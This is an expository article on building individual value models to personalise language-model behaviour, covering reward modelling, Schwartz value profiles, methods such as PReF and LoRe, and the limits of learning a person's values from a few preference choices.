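# Using a model of one person's values to govern an AI system's behaviour: methods, data and computing costs

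## What an individual value model is, and the steps from a person's values to a system's behaviour

An individual value model is a learned representation of what one person cares about, which an AI system uses to choose or shape its behaviour for that person. The model may be a set of numbers inside a neural network, or it may be a value profile, which gives scores or short descriptions for a list of named values. The AI systems are mostly language models, which are programs that learn to continue text from a vast amount of it and that companies then train further to answer requests. Such a system normally has the same default behaviour for every user. An individual value model lets the system vary that behaviour on matters where people reasonably differ.

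The example throughout is a woman who has been offered a job abroad while her father is ill. She asks an AI system whether she should take the job. No reference work holds the answer, and two sensible people in her position could decide differently without either being wrong. Such requests are fairly common. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) sampled 10,000 opening requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and found that 25% of the requests for personal advice involved a conflict between values. Researchers also write test cases of this kind. The scenarios in *Model vs. User* (2026) include leaving a stable job, which sets self-direction against security.

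### How a language model gets one default behaviour

After its first round of training, a language model only continues text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a large Llama model given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplied the right name, then continued with text about governors, senators and gambling law.

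The classic method for turning such a model into an assistant has three steps. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, with the help of about 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote good answers to requests, and the researchers trained the model to imitate them. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's responses to the same request. Each ranking was split into preference pairs, which consist of two responses to one request and a record of which one the person preferred. Nine ranked responses yield 36 pairs. The researchers used these pairs to train a reward model, a second network that gives any response a score meant to reflect how much a person would want it. In the last step, the language model wrote responses, the reward model scored them, and training shifted the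 language model towards higher-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from its behaviour at the start of the step.

The reward model learns by the Bradley-Terry rule, which dates from 1952. Under this rule the chance that a person prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference *d* between their two rewards:

chance of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

This is the logistic function. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probability. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. At a difference of 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose the higher-scoring response and 1.31 if they chose the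 other.

The formula does not record who made each choice. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) uses the example of a group in which 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like answers with careful qualifications. The reward difference that best fits their pooled choices is about 0.41, the natural logarithm of 60/40. The fit would give the same value if every annotator picked the direct answer six times in ten, so it cannot show whether annotators disagree with each other or are each undecided. The last training step then makes things worse for the 40%, because it pushes the language model towards the higher-scoring response rather than towards a 60/40 mixture.

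Reward modelling could have developed differently. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) set it out as a research programme for one system and one user. It proposed learning what the user wants separately from how to achieve it. It did not try to settle whose preferences should count.

By 2022, the preferences used in practice came from a small group of contractors, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. The researchers' instructions shaped their choices, and OpenAI's customers supplied most of the requests. The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, which matches the figure above only by coincidence. Some of the remaining disagreement must come from carelessness and some from real differences in taste, but the data cannot separate the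 two because most comparisons had only one labeller each.

Training on preferences has since become one part of a longer process, which Lambert describes in the current version of his book. That process also rewards answers a computer can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. Many projects now use comparisons made by an AI instead of by people. Companies also train a stable personality into their models and publish documents describing the behaviour they intend, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Today's default behaviour therefore reflects both pooled preferences and company policy, but it is still a single default. A user can ask for something else in the prompt, but she has to think of doing so and know what to ask for.

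### Values, preferences and instructions

The woman with the job offer gives an instruction when she types, "Set out the case for going and the case for staying, in under 300 words." She expresses a preference between responses when the system shows her two, one that begins with her father's care and one that begins with her career, and she picks the first. She also holds a value, which is that people should be there when their family need them, even if their work suffers somewhat.

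Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, take a definition from the philosopher Charles Taylor: values are criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. Their example is picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend. Whether the place is open matters, but only as a means. Whether it allows an intimate conversation says something about what the chooser cherishes, so only the second criterion is a value. (In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning behind the last training step, "value" also means a numerical estimate of future reward. That sense plays no part here.)

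The 300-word limit applies to one request and her choice between the two responses applies to one pair, but a value should also apply to requests she has not made yet, such as one about how to divide the cost of a carer with her brother. Poole and Jahanbakhsh base their method on this assumption, drawing on psychology research that treats values as stable across situations. They argue that past choices in particular tasks are too tied to those tasks to guide a system in new ones.

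Inferring values from preferences is hard, though. She may have picked the first response because it put her father first, or because it was shorter. The philosopher Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) describes the general problem, which is that many different reward functions fit the same observed behaviour. If she has already turned down two jobs abroad, devotion to her father, a dislike of moving, and two poor offers would explain her refusals equally well. Preferences also adapt to circumstances. Somebody who has looked after relatives since her teens may have stopped wanting jobs abroad because she never expected to be free to take one, and a system that learned from her choices would treat her lowered expectations as one of her values.

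Getting from values to behaviour is no easier. Suppose her value profile ranks both independence and care for family near the top. A response could recommend staying, recommend going and explain how to arrange good care from a distance, or lay out both options and leave the decision to her. Which of these serves her depends on how ill her father is, whether her brother lives nearby and whether the employer can wait, none of which is in the profile. It also depends on whether she wants a recommendation at all. For this reason, Poole and Jahanbakhsh aim only to make the priorities in a response match those in the profile, not to predict what users will decide or to agree with them.

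How much guidance a value gives also depends on its wording. Klingefjord and colleagues object to one-word values such as "freedom" because nobody can judge a response by them. They prefer values worded more like questions about the response, such as whether it encourages the person to make her own choice without pushing an agenda. Such a value is easier to check, but it applies to a particular kind of situation and may not carry over to others as a broad value would.

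### One person, a group or everyone

The argument against training for the average starts with people in the minority, like the 40% who wanted qualifications. Gârbacea points out that more people fall into a minority as the number of issues grows. If opinion split 60/40 on three unrelated matters, only about 22% of people would side with the majority on all three, so a system built to the majority's taste would mismatch most users' views on at least one. Gârbacea also cites Arrow's theorem, a result in economics showing that no method of combining individual rankings into a collective one can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions at once. Gârbacea concedes that the theorem does not apply directly to reward models, but it is still true that every way of averaging people's preferences favours some people over others.

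Adapting to a demographic group would take fewer resources than adapting to a person. Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) tested how well it works in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* They turned about 93,000 people's answers to the World Values Survey, an international study of attitudes, into plain statements. They then tried to predict answers they had held back for 800 of these people. The results below are for the coarser version of the questions, most of which offer two sides to choose from.

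| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 45% |
| GPT-4o, knowing nothing about the person | 55% |
| GPT-4o, demographic facts only | 60% |
| GPT-4o, 50 of the person's own statements | 61% |
| GPT-4o, 200 of the person's own statements | 63% |
| Most common answer across all respondents | 65% |
| Most common answer among the respondents most like this person in their other answers | 74% |

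Jiang and colleagues conclude that demographic facts cannot stand in for a person's values, and adding such facts to a person's own statements brought GPT-4o no significant gain. But the table supports individual modelling less strongly than that conclusion suggests. Given 200 statements about a person, GPT-4o did slightly worse than a rule that always predicts the majority answer. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, so this result doesn't show what current systems can do. The last row is better evidence, and it shows that a person's answers do carry information about the individual. A simple statistical method that used those answers scored nine points more than the majority rule, which scored 65 by relying on what people have in common.

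Results from preference pairs are less encouraging than those from surveys. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) splits a reward model into a part that all users share and a part specific to each user. On two large collections of real preference pairs, the user-specific part did not reliably improve prediction. One plausible reason is that survey questions are directly about values, while a choice between two chatbot responses may depend on length or tone.

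Training on pooled feedback has also worked well. Ouyang and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on human feedback, and contractors preferred its responses to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Contractors who had produced none of the training data liked the trained models about as much as those who had.

There are reasons besides prediction to keep a single standard. If a system behaves the same way for everyone, an outsider can audit it, users know what to expect, and a regulator can hold the company to account. A system that learns what moves each user could use that knowledge to manipulate her, and one that caters to her present values may make her less likely to revise them. A shared standard can also draw on the values of many more people than 40 contractors. Klingefjord and colleagues had a chatbot interview 500 Americans about how an AI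 should respond to three divisive requests, including one about abortion, and then asked the participants which of the resulting values were wiser in each context. About 89% thought the outcome fair, even if their own value was not chosen as the wisest. This is good evidence that people can accept a common standard they would not have written themselves, but it is not evidence that the resulting advice would suit each of them.

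Gârbacea's reply is to personalise within bounds. Style, tone and level of detail can vary freely, but factual accuracy, safety-critical information and protection against harm to third parties must stay the same for everyone. Value-laden and emotionally charged subjects fall in between, and there a system may adapt to the person only if she can see and correct what it has inferred about her. The question about the job abroad belongs in this middle group. It mostly concerns the woman herself, which is the best reason to answer it by her values rather than the average person's. But the answer also affects her father, and a model of her values contains no information about his values.

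### The steps from values to behaviour

Several steps lead from her values to a response, and each can fail. A developer first chooses a form for the model, and a fixed list of values may leave out what she cares about most. The evidence about her may be too thin, or may come from a bad week. The fitted model then needs checking, because it may describe people in general rather than her. For each request, the system has to work out which of her values are at stake, and it may choose ambition when the real issue is her father. The response has to follow those values, but it may mention family warmly and still give the same advice as before. A method that does all this well may need too much storage or computation, or be too slow, to run for millions of people. Tests can mislead, since a response may score well merely by naming her values. Finally, her values have no bearing on her father's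 prognosis, and they cannot override rules that apply to every user. A system that misses these limits may tell her what she would like to hear about how long he has to live.

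## Choosing a form for the value model

A value model has to record what each value means to the person in practice, such as what counts as caring for family, and how they rank it against their other values. The woman with the job offer and her brother might both put family first, but to her that means being in the house with their father, while to him it means paying for the best carer available. Advice that suits one of them could therefore annoy the other.

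*Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) formalises this distinction. It defines an alignment function for each value, which takes an option and returns a number for how far the option promotes or demotes that value. Together, the alignment functions make up the grounding function, which represents what the values mean. An aggregation function then combines the alignment numbers into a person's ranking of the options, which is her value system. The paper's example is a driver choosing between two routes. In both columns, numbers closer to zero are better.

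| | Efficiency (time) | Sustainability (fuel) | Total, with weights 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City-centre route | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Motorway route | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The driver gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability and still prefers the slower motorway, because it saves so much fuel. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that such results depend on the units of measurement. Doubling the unit of fuel would halve the fuel figures and change the totals to −4.6 and −4.8, so the same weights would favour the city centre. The claim that efficiency matters twice as much to her therefore can't be interpreted without the units, which are part of each value's meaning.

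The method first learns what each value means from experts, who compare options on one value at a time. It then learns each person's weights from their observed choices through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would explain their behaviour. Learning the two separately only works if everyone means roughly the same thing by each value. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that people may differ, since fairness may mean balanced give and take to one person and an equal division of work to another. The brother and sister would also violate this assumption. The paper tested the method only in simulations of firefighting and of route choice in Shanghai, so the results cannot show how often it fails among real people.

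A value model can take several forms, which differ in where they store the meanings and how much of the ranking they can represent.

### Scores on named values

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz defines values as goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in a person's life. His original theory had 10 values. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divided these into 19 narrower ones.

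| Group | Values, in order around the circle |
|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence–dependability, benevolence–caring, universalism–tolerance, universalism–concern, universalism–nature, humility |
| Conservation | Conformity–interpersonal, conformity–rules, tradition, security–societal, security–personal, face |
| Self-enhancement | Power–resources, power–dominance, achievement, hedonism |
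| Openness to change | Stimulation, self-direction–action, self-direction–thought |

Benevolence covers people close to you, and universalism covers everyone else and nature. Face means protecting your public image. Humility, face and hedonism each sit on the border between two groups.

The theory's main claim is about the order of the values, which Schwartz arranges in a circle, so the last row of the table is next to the first. One action can usually serve neighbouring values, such as hedonism and stimulation, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Defying authority, for example, serves self-direction and stimulation but goes against conformity. Researchers draw the boundaries between values for convenience, like the boundaries between colours on a colour wheel, and can work with 10 values or 4.

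Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022) tested the order of values around the circle with 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, and the pooled answers matched it exactly. But an order that holds across a population may not describe one person's dilemma. Caring and self-direction are near each other on the circle, which suggests that people can often pursue both at once, but they conflict in the woman's decision about the job abroad. Achievement is across the circle from caring, so a system that used the circle to guess what was troubling her would look for ambition and could miss her wish for independence.

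Researchers measure the 19 values with the Portrait Values Questionnaire. It has 57 items, three for each value. Each item describes a person in one sentence, such as "It is important to her to have a good time" for hedonism. Respondents rate how much the person is like them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). Most people finish in four to eight minutes (Schwartz, 2021, *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*). The items never mention values, because many people have not put their own values into words but can recognise them in somebody else.

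To score the answers, the researcher averages the three for each value, then subtracts the person's mean across all 57 answers. Suppose the woman's mean is 4.2. She answers 6, 6 and 5 on the items for benevolence–caring, which average 5.67, so her centred score is +1.47. Her answers for achievement are 4, 5 and 4, which average 4.33 and give +0.13. A negative score would mean that a value matters less to her than her other values do, not that she opposes it. Across the 49 groups, the median group average was +0.79 for benevolence–caring and −1.40 for power–dominance, so a profile with care near the top and power at the bottom is typical.

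Schwartz centres ratings because people use rating scales differently and because, in his view, behaviour depends on trade-offs between values. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, show that centring also removes differences in how highly people rate values overall. If the brother answered every item exactly one point lower than his sister, their centred profiles would be identical. He may just be a cautious rater, or values may guide him less in general. In five samples that used older questionnaires for the 10 values, respondents' mean ratings correlated at 0.978 or higher with the main dimension on which their ratings varied, which accounted for 27% to 46% of the variation. Centring removes nearly all of that dimension, so a system that works from centred scores would hold the brother to his values as firmly as it held his sister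 to hers.

Each value is also measured by only three items. Schwartz and Cieciuch used Cronbach's alpha to measure how well the items for each value agree with one another, and set a modest threshold of 0.60. Fifteen of the values met it in at least 41 of the 49 groups. Security–personal met it in 16 and humility in only 4, so a system should not rely heavily on one person's humility score.

A person who has the definitions can read a profile like this and correct it by changing a score or retaking the questionnaire. Changing one score slightly shifts the others. If she raises her average for achievement by one point, her overall mean rises by 1/19, and every other centred score falls by about 0.05.

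She cannot correct the meanings, because the profile does not record them. "Devotion to the welfare of in-group members" covers both her idea of care and her brother's, and nothing in the profile shows which one the language model should apply. One set of scores also cannot record that she puts family first at home and achievement first at work. Schwartz accepts that a person's priorities in a specific setting may differ from their general ones, and suggests rewording the instructions to measure priorities in that setting.

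### A prose description

Meanings and conditions are easy to write down in sentences. A description of the woman might read: "While her father is seriously ill she puts his care first, and by care she means being there herself. Once he is stable she would want to work abroad. She dislikes being told what to do." Nineteen scores could not record these conditions or how she likes to receive advice. She can check the description in a few seconds and correct any mistakes.

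Scores can also be converted into prose. For one comparison condition, Poole and Jahanbakhsh gave each of the 19 values a label, ranging from "Strongly prioritizes" to "Much lower priority", and put the labels and definitions into the prompt. Any language model can use a profile in this form, but it contains slightly less information about the person than the scores do, since two values with different scores can get the same label.

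The drawback of a prose description is that it gives no fixed rule for choosing between two responses. The language model has to interpret the description afresh for each request, deciding, for example, how ill someone must be to count as "seriously ill". Two models may decide differently, and so may the same model on two occasions. This also limits what correction achieves, because the woman can't tell from the edited text whether her change will affect the advice.

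### Weights on base reward functions

A reward model avoids this by giving each response a number. Two methods from 2025 make that number personal in almost the same way: PReF, from Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, and a method from Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*. Both compute the reward of response *y* to request *x* for user *u* as a weighted sum:

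r_u(x,y) = w_1 f_1(x,y) + ... + w_J f_J(x,y)

Each *f* is a base reward function, which scores a response the same way for every user. The *w*'s are the user's own weights on these functions. In the terms of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, the functions represent what the values mean, and the weights represent how the user ranks them. For a new user, the system estimates only *J* weights from her choices between pairs of responses.

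Suppose one function, *f*_1, rewards attention to family and the other, *f*_2, rewards attention to career. The woman has weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and a colleague with the same job offer has weights of 0.2 and 0.8.

| Response | f_1 | f_2 | Reward for the woman | Reward for the colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, which opens with the father's care | 3 | 1 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| B, which opens with the career | 1 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

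A's score minus B's is 1.4 for the woman and −0.4 for the colleague. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, there is an 80% chance that the woman prefers A and a 40% chance that the colleague does.

The names "family" and "career" are only for the example. PReF and LoRe don't name their functions. Training finds a set of functions that explains many users' choices, but other sets would explain them equally well. For example, *f*_1 and *f*_2 could be replaced with their sum, *g*_1 = *f*_1 + *f*_2, and their difference, *g*_2 = *f*_1 − *f*_2. Response A would then score 4 and 2, and response B would score 3 and −1. With weights of 0.5 and 0.3 for the woman and 0.5 and −0.3 for the colleague, all four rewards stay the same. Her reward for A, for instance, is still 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 = 2.6.

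The same trick works with any invertible matrix *R*, meaning any mixing of the functions that can be undone:

wᵀf = (wᵀR⁻¹)(Rf)

Different sets of functions, with weights adjusted to match, can make exactly the same predictions, so no amount of choice data can show which set is right. Shenfeld and colleagues ran into this problem in training, where the functions or the weights tended to grow very large. They added a penalty on large weights, which fixes the scale. The functions are still not unique, because rotating them and the weights together changes neither the predictions nor the penalty.

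This makes fitted weights hard to read. The woman can't interpret a weight of 0.3 on *g*_2 unless somebody works out what *g*_2 rewards, and another training run could produce different functions. She can't realistically set the weights herself either, because, as Bose and colleagues point out, people find it difficult to say precisely what weights they want. She can correct the model only by making more choices. A developer could instead use named functions, perhaps one for each of Schwartz's values. The woman could then read her weights, but her model would leave out anything not on the list.

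PReF and LoRe differ in which weights they allow. PReF accepts any real number, while LoRe requires weights that are zero or more and add up to one. LoRe's rule would forbid the colleague's weights of 0.5 and −0.3, although the same person's weights under the original functions were allowed. The rule also excludes some people altogether. If response C scores one point higher than response D on both family and career, every user the rule permits must prefer C with a probability of exactly 73%. LoRe therefore cannot represent someone who wants the system to stay out of both subjects and just list the visa requirements.

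LoRe's training could get round this by learning an extra function that rewards staying out of personal matters, but it would probably do so only if enough of the training users wanted that. The model might still be unable to represent a new user with unusual tastes. Because its weights must add up to one, LoRe also cannot distinguish a person who holds her priorities firmly from one who holds the same priorities loosely. Centring questionnaire answers loses much the same information. PReF does not have this requirement, so it could give the woman weights of 1.6 and 0.4, which keep the same balance but raise her probability of preferring A from 80% to 94%. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also rule out negative weights, so their agents can be indifferent to a value but can never want less of it.

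Even with negative weights, a weighted sum lets enough of one thing make up for a lack of another, as happened with the motorway. Some people don't treat their values this way. For example, no salary would persuade them to leave a dying parent. A weighted sum can only approximate such a person's values, by using a very large weight.

### A learned code

The last form is an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network learns as a summary of a person. Some embeddings are only eight numbers long. Bose and colleagues describe two versions. In variational preference learning, one network computes the embedding from the person's past choices, and another computes a reward from the embedding and a response. The reward need not be a weighted sum, so it can capture hard limits and exceptions. The other version, PAL, represents the person as an ideal point in a space and ranks responses by how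 close they are to that point.

An ideal point is useful when someone wants a moderate amount of something. If directness runs from 0 to 10 and the woman likes 5, an ideal point at 5 ranks a response scoring 5 above responses scoring 2 or 9. A weight on directness can't do this, because it always favours either the most direct response or the least. The forms overlap, however, as Bose and colleagues show that one variant of PAL is a special case of their weighted sum. They also argue that codes need a lot of data from each user and work poorly for new users, but they developed a competing method.

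A code is the hardest form for a person to inspect or correct. None of its numbers has a meaning of its own, and they mix what she means by "care" with how highly she ranks it. If the system learned her code during a bad week, she can't see that, and she can only correct it by deleting evidence or adding more. A code on its own therefore fails Gârbacea's condition that she can see and correct what the system has inferred, which is a good reason not to rely on one for the question about the job.

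### The case for thick models of value

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that three common ways of representing what people care about are inadequate: utility functions, which give each outcome a number; preference orderings, which only rank the outcomes; and free text. It argues instead for "thick" models of value, which would restrict what can count as a value and record how values support one another.

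Edelman and colleagues object to preferences mainly because choices reflect a person's values mixed with other influences, such as addiction, fashion and social pressure. Preferences also leave out reasons. Someone may look after her health to be there for her children, but a preference ordering records only that she ranks health highly. Without the reason, a system cannot distinguish a change of mind she would endorse from one she was manipulated into. Economists have proposed setting aside choices made under addiction or bias. Edelman and colleagues reply that deciding which choices to set aside requires a view of what is good for people, which preferences do not provide.

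This criticism applies directly to fitted weights and learned codes, since both start from choices between responses.

Edelman and colleagues argue against using free text for the value model. They give the example of a system instructed to be helpful, which a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam. Supplying the answers, refusing, and explaining the ideas behind the questions could each count as helpful, and the text doesn't specify which one does. Free text can also include political slogans, as well as suggestions from the system that the user merely went along with. The system could ask the user what she means, but it would have no standard for deciding when it had understood her.

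Schwartz's scores avoid some of these problems. His fixed list of values excludes fads and cravings, and its circular arrangement shows which values tend to conflict. But the scores don't include the person's reasons either.

Edelman and colleagues compare a thick model to a grammar, which limits the form of a sentence but not its content. They cite Klingefjord and colleagues, who record a value as the things a person pays attention to when making a meaningful choice. The two papers share several authors.

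There is little evidence yet that thick models lead to better advice, since Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. The example from Klingefjord and colleagues is also text that a language model has to interpret. A stricter format improves what goes into the description, but nobody can prove in advance how a model will apply "whether she feels supported", any more than they can for "helpful". Developers can measure how consistently a model applies a description by trying it on many requests, but they can do the same for ordinary prose.

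Restricting what counts as a value also means overruling some people. Edelman and colleagues would exclude acquiring wealth, for example, because they consider it merely instrumental. Schwartz's list includes power–resources, which his questionnaire measures partly by asking about being wealthy. Most people rate power–resources low, with a median group average of −1.33, but a few presumably do want wealth for its own sake. A model of such a person's values that leaves this out describes what its designers think the person should care about. Schwartz's list is the better starting point here because it takes no position on which values are good.

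The complaint about missing reasons is harder to answer. If the woman's father recovers or moves in with her brother, a model that has only recorded "care above independence" will still favour the advice to stay. A prose description can include the reason, if somebody thinks to write it down. As a compromise for weights, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest keeping them simple but letting them change under conditions that a person can read. A driver might favour efficiency in general and sustainability in densely populated areas. The woman's model could likewise put care first while her father is seriously ill and independence first otherwise. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues leave this for future work, including whether a system could learn such conditions from behaviour.

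## Gathering evidence about the person: how much data is needed

After a developer chooses a form for the value model, the system needs evidence to fill it in. The woman with the job offer could answer a questionnaire, choose between pairs of responses, let the system read her old messages, or correct a description the system drafted. Each method takes some of her time, reduces her privacy, or does both.

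| Evidence | Her time | What she discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Value questionnaire with 57 items | 4 to 8 minutes | Her ratings on a fixed list |
| 10 to 20 choices between responses | About 7 minutes | Which response she preferred each time |
| Old messages and conversations | None | Everything in them, including facts about other people |
| Correcting a description | Seconds per correction | Only what she decides to write |

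The estimate of how long choices take comes from *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025). Its 960 participants took 7.5 minutes on average to make 10 or 20 comparisons and then judge three final results. They compared either images or answers to questions about food, and two pieces of advice about a sick father would probably take longer to read.

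Using her old messages takes none of her time, but they are the most intrusive source. They would include her father's diagnosis and perhaps her brother's finances, and neither man agreed to share these. Jiang and colleagues warn that people may disclose even more once they start treating a system tailored to their values as if it were human. Messages are also hard to interpret, because she didn't write them to explain her values, and she may describe her ambitions differently to her manager and to a friend. A short set of choices reveals less and can stay on her phone. *FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) proposes storing each user's answers on their own device and training their model there.

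Correction is quick, but she can only correct what she notices and can put into words. One comparison suggests that many people describe their own wishes poorly. In the PRISM collection of conversations, about 1,500 people judged chatbot responses and wrote instructions for how a chatbot should treat them. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these instructions and PReF, their method based on choices, against unpersonalised responses. Responses that followed the written instructions were preferred 62% of the time, while PReF's were preferred 77% of the time after five choices and 80% after ten. However, GPT-4o simulated the participants, so these figures reflect a language model's guesses about what they would like. Fixing a mistake in a draft may also be easier than writing instructions from scratch.

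### Why a separate reward model needs so many choices

The most direct way to use her choices would be to train a reward model for her alone. Shenfeld and colleagues, citing earlier work, say this usually takes thousands of comparisons. In their test with simulated users, such a model needed more than 500, about 25 times as many as PReF. Pădurean and colleagues' sessions work out at roughly 25 seconds per comparison, and at that pace 500 would take her about three and a half hours.

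A reward model needs this much data because it has at least hundreds of millions of adjustable numbers, so it can fit the same choices in many ways. If the 30 responses she has picked so far all mention her father but also happen to be short, only further choices can show which feature mattered to her.

Thonet and colleagues trained a full reward model on 64 choices by each of ten simulated characters from a fantasy game, who picked one of three actions in each situation. The model reproduced 96% of the choices it had trained on but predicted only 64% of new ones, which means much of what it had learned was specific to the training examples.

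Their alternative learns just 20 numbers per person, one weight for each of 20 features. GPT-4o generates the features from the questions and possible answers, choosing ones on which the answers differ, such as how humorous they are. A small language model then scores every answer from 1 to 5 on each feature, so only the weights have to be learned from the person's choices. This version reproduced 75% of the training choices and predicted 69% of the new ones. Because the features have names from the start, she could also see what each of her weights means. PReF's learned dimensions need labelling first, which Shenfeld and colleagues did by showing GPT-4 the responses at each extreme. This produced labels such as "Informal vs. Formal".

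### Estimating a few weights: how PReF works

PReF gets its base reward functions from other people's choices. Many users first judge the same pairs of responses, which gives a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair. Shenfeld and colleagues' simpler dataset had 100 pairs and 84 simulated users, each with two traits, such as liking concise responses and liking formal ones.

Training fits a small set of scores for each pair and weights for each user so that together they reproduce the table. It starts from singular value decomposition, a standard way to approximate a large table with a few underlying patterns. A neural network then computes the scores from the text of the responses, and training adjusts the network and the user weights together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. When Shenfeld and colleagues started from random numbers instead, the results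 varied much more between runs.

For a new user the functions stay fixed, and PReF estimates only her weights *w*. For each choice she makes, let *d* be the list of scores of the response she chose minus those of the response she rejected. PReF finds the weights that minimise

Σ log(1 + e^(−w·d)) + (β/2)(w_1² + ... + w_J²)

This is regularized logistic regression. The first term sums the Bradley-Terry penalty over her choices. The second term, with strength β, pulls the weights towards zero. Without it, a single choice would push them towards infinity, because larger weights in the right direction would always fit that choice better. The expression has only one minimum, so the calculation is quick and stable.

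In the earlier example, the woman preferred response A, which opens with her father's care, to response B, which opens with her career. A scored two points higher on family and one point lower on career, so *d* is (2, −1). With β set to 1, this one choice gives estimated weights of 0.47 on family and −0.24 on career, while her true weights were 0.8 and 0.2. The career estimate has the wrong sign because the only choice observed so far favoured the response that scored lower on career.

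PReF chooses the next question to reduce such errors. It keeps a matrix that records how much her answers have established in each direction:

H = βI + Σ p(1 − p) d dᵀ

Here *I* is the identity matrix and *p* is the probability the current weights give to each of her choices. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when *p* is 50%, so PReF learns most from questions whose answers it could not predict. Its uncertainty about a new pair is proportional to √(dᵀH⁻¹d).

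In the example, *p* is 0.76. For pairs whose score difference has length 1, the uncertainty is 0.73 in the direction she has already been asked about and 1 at right angles to it. That second direction is (1, 2), so the next pair should contain one response that scores higher than the other on both family and career. For example, one response could discuss her whole situation and the other could only list the visa requirements. Her answer would show whether she wants the system to discuss her personal life at all, which her first choice could not reveal.

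PReF generates two responses that differ in the chosen direction and asks her to pick one. In simulations, 15 questions selected this way worked as well as more than 40 chosen at random. More functions can describe more kinds of people, but each adds a weight to estimate from her few answers. With 40 answers per user, Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit from using more than six functions.

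### PReF's test with real users

Shenfeld and colleagues say that 10 to 20 questions are enough. They tested this with 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. Each volunteer made 30 choices. PReF selected the first 15 questions and used the answers to estimate the volunteer's weights. In the other 15, the volunteer chose between a personalised response and GPT-4o's ordinary one. Volunteers chose the personalised response 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%).

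This figure doesn't isolate the effect of personalisation. The researchers could not retrain GPT-4o, so they had it revise its ordinary response to suit various random pairs of traits, and PReF picked the revision that scored highest for each volunteer. Starting from the same response sensibly kept the content similar, but it also meant that volunteers were comparing a revised response with an unrevised one. Most people might prefer a revised response, even one tailored to someone else.

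A revision chosen for a different volunteer would have been a better control, because without one nobody can tell how much of the advantage came from knowing the person. Some volunteers chose the personalised response almost every time and others were close to indifferent. PReF may have suited some of them better, or some people may just like revised text more than others do.

The test was also about style. The base functions came from the 84 simulated users, whose traits concerned qualities such as length, formality, humour and politeness. None of the functions was trained to distinguish advice that puts family first from advice that puts independence first. The result is fair evidence that 15 choices can improve on a default response, but it provides almost no evidence about values.

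### What ten answers can establish

A choice between two responses carries at most one bit of information, so ten choices carry at most ten bits. Ten choices have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences of answers, so a system that knows nothing else about a user can arrive at no more than 1,024 different models. Selecting the questions well doesn't raise this limit, because each sequence of answers still leads to only one model.

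Inconsistent answers make the practical limit much lower. If the woman picks the response that suits her better only 80% of the time, as her weights predict for A and B, each answer carries at most 0.28 bits. Ten answers then carry at most 2.8 bits, enough to tell about seven profiles apart.

People's values vary far more than that. In the coarser version of the survey that Jiang and colleagues used, a person could answer the 253 questions in about 4 × 10⁸⁶ ways. If all of these were equally likely, identifying one person's set of answers would take at least 288 answers to two-option questions. But answers to different questions are related. For example, somebody who prays every day probably also believes in God. Methods like PReF rely on such patterns.

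The same arithmetic helps explain why simulated users are easy to learn about. Seven error-free answers would be enough to identify any of PReF's 84 types. Thonet and colleagues' second dataset had eight types of user, who chose among four explanations per question, so two well-designed questions could in principle have distinguished all eight. Their method stayed accurate on this dataset with only 16 answers, but that is weak evidence that 16 would be enough for a real person.

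The rest of the woman's model comes from the users whose choices trained the base functions, in PReF, or from what the language models have already learned about text, in Thonet and colleagues' method. This is a reasonable way to make up for scarce data, but it limits what her answers can change. If no function distinguishes sitting with her father from paying for a good carer, more answers from her would not add that distinction to her model.

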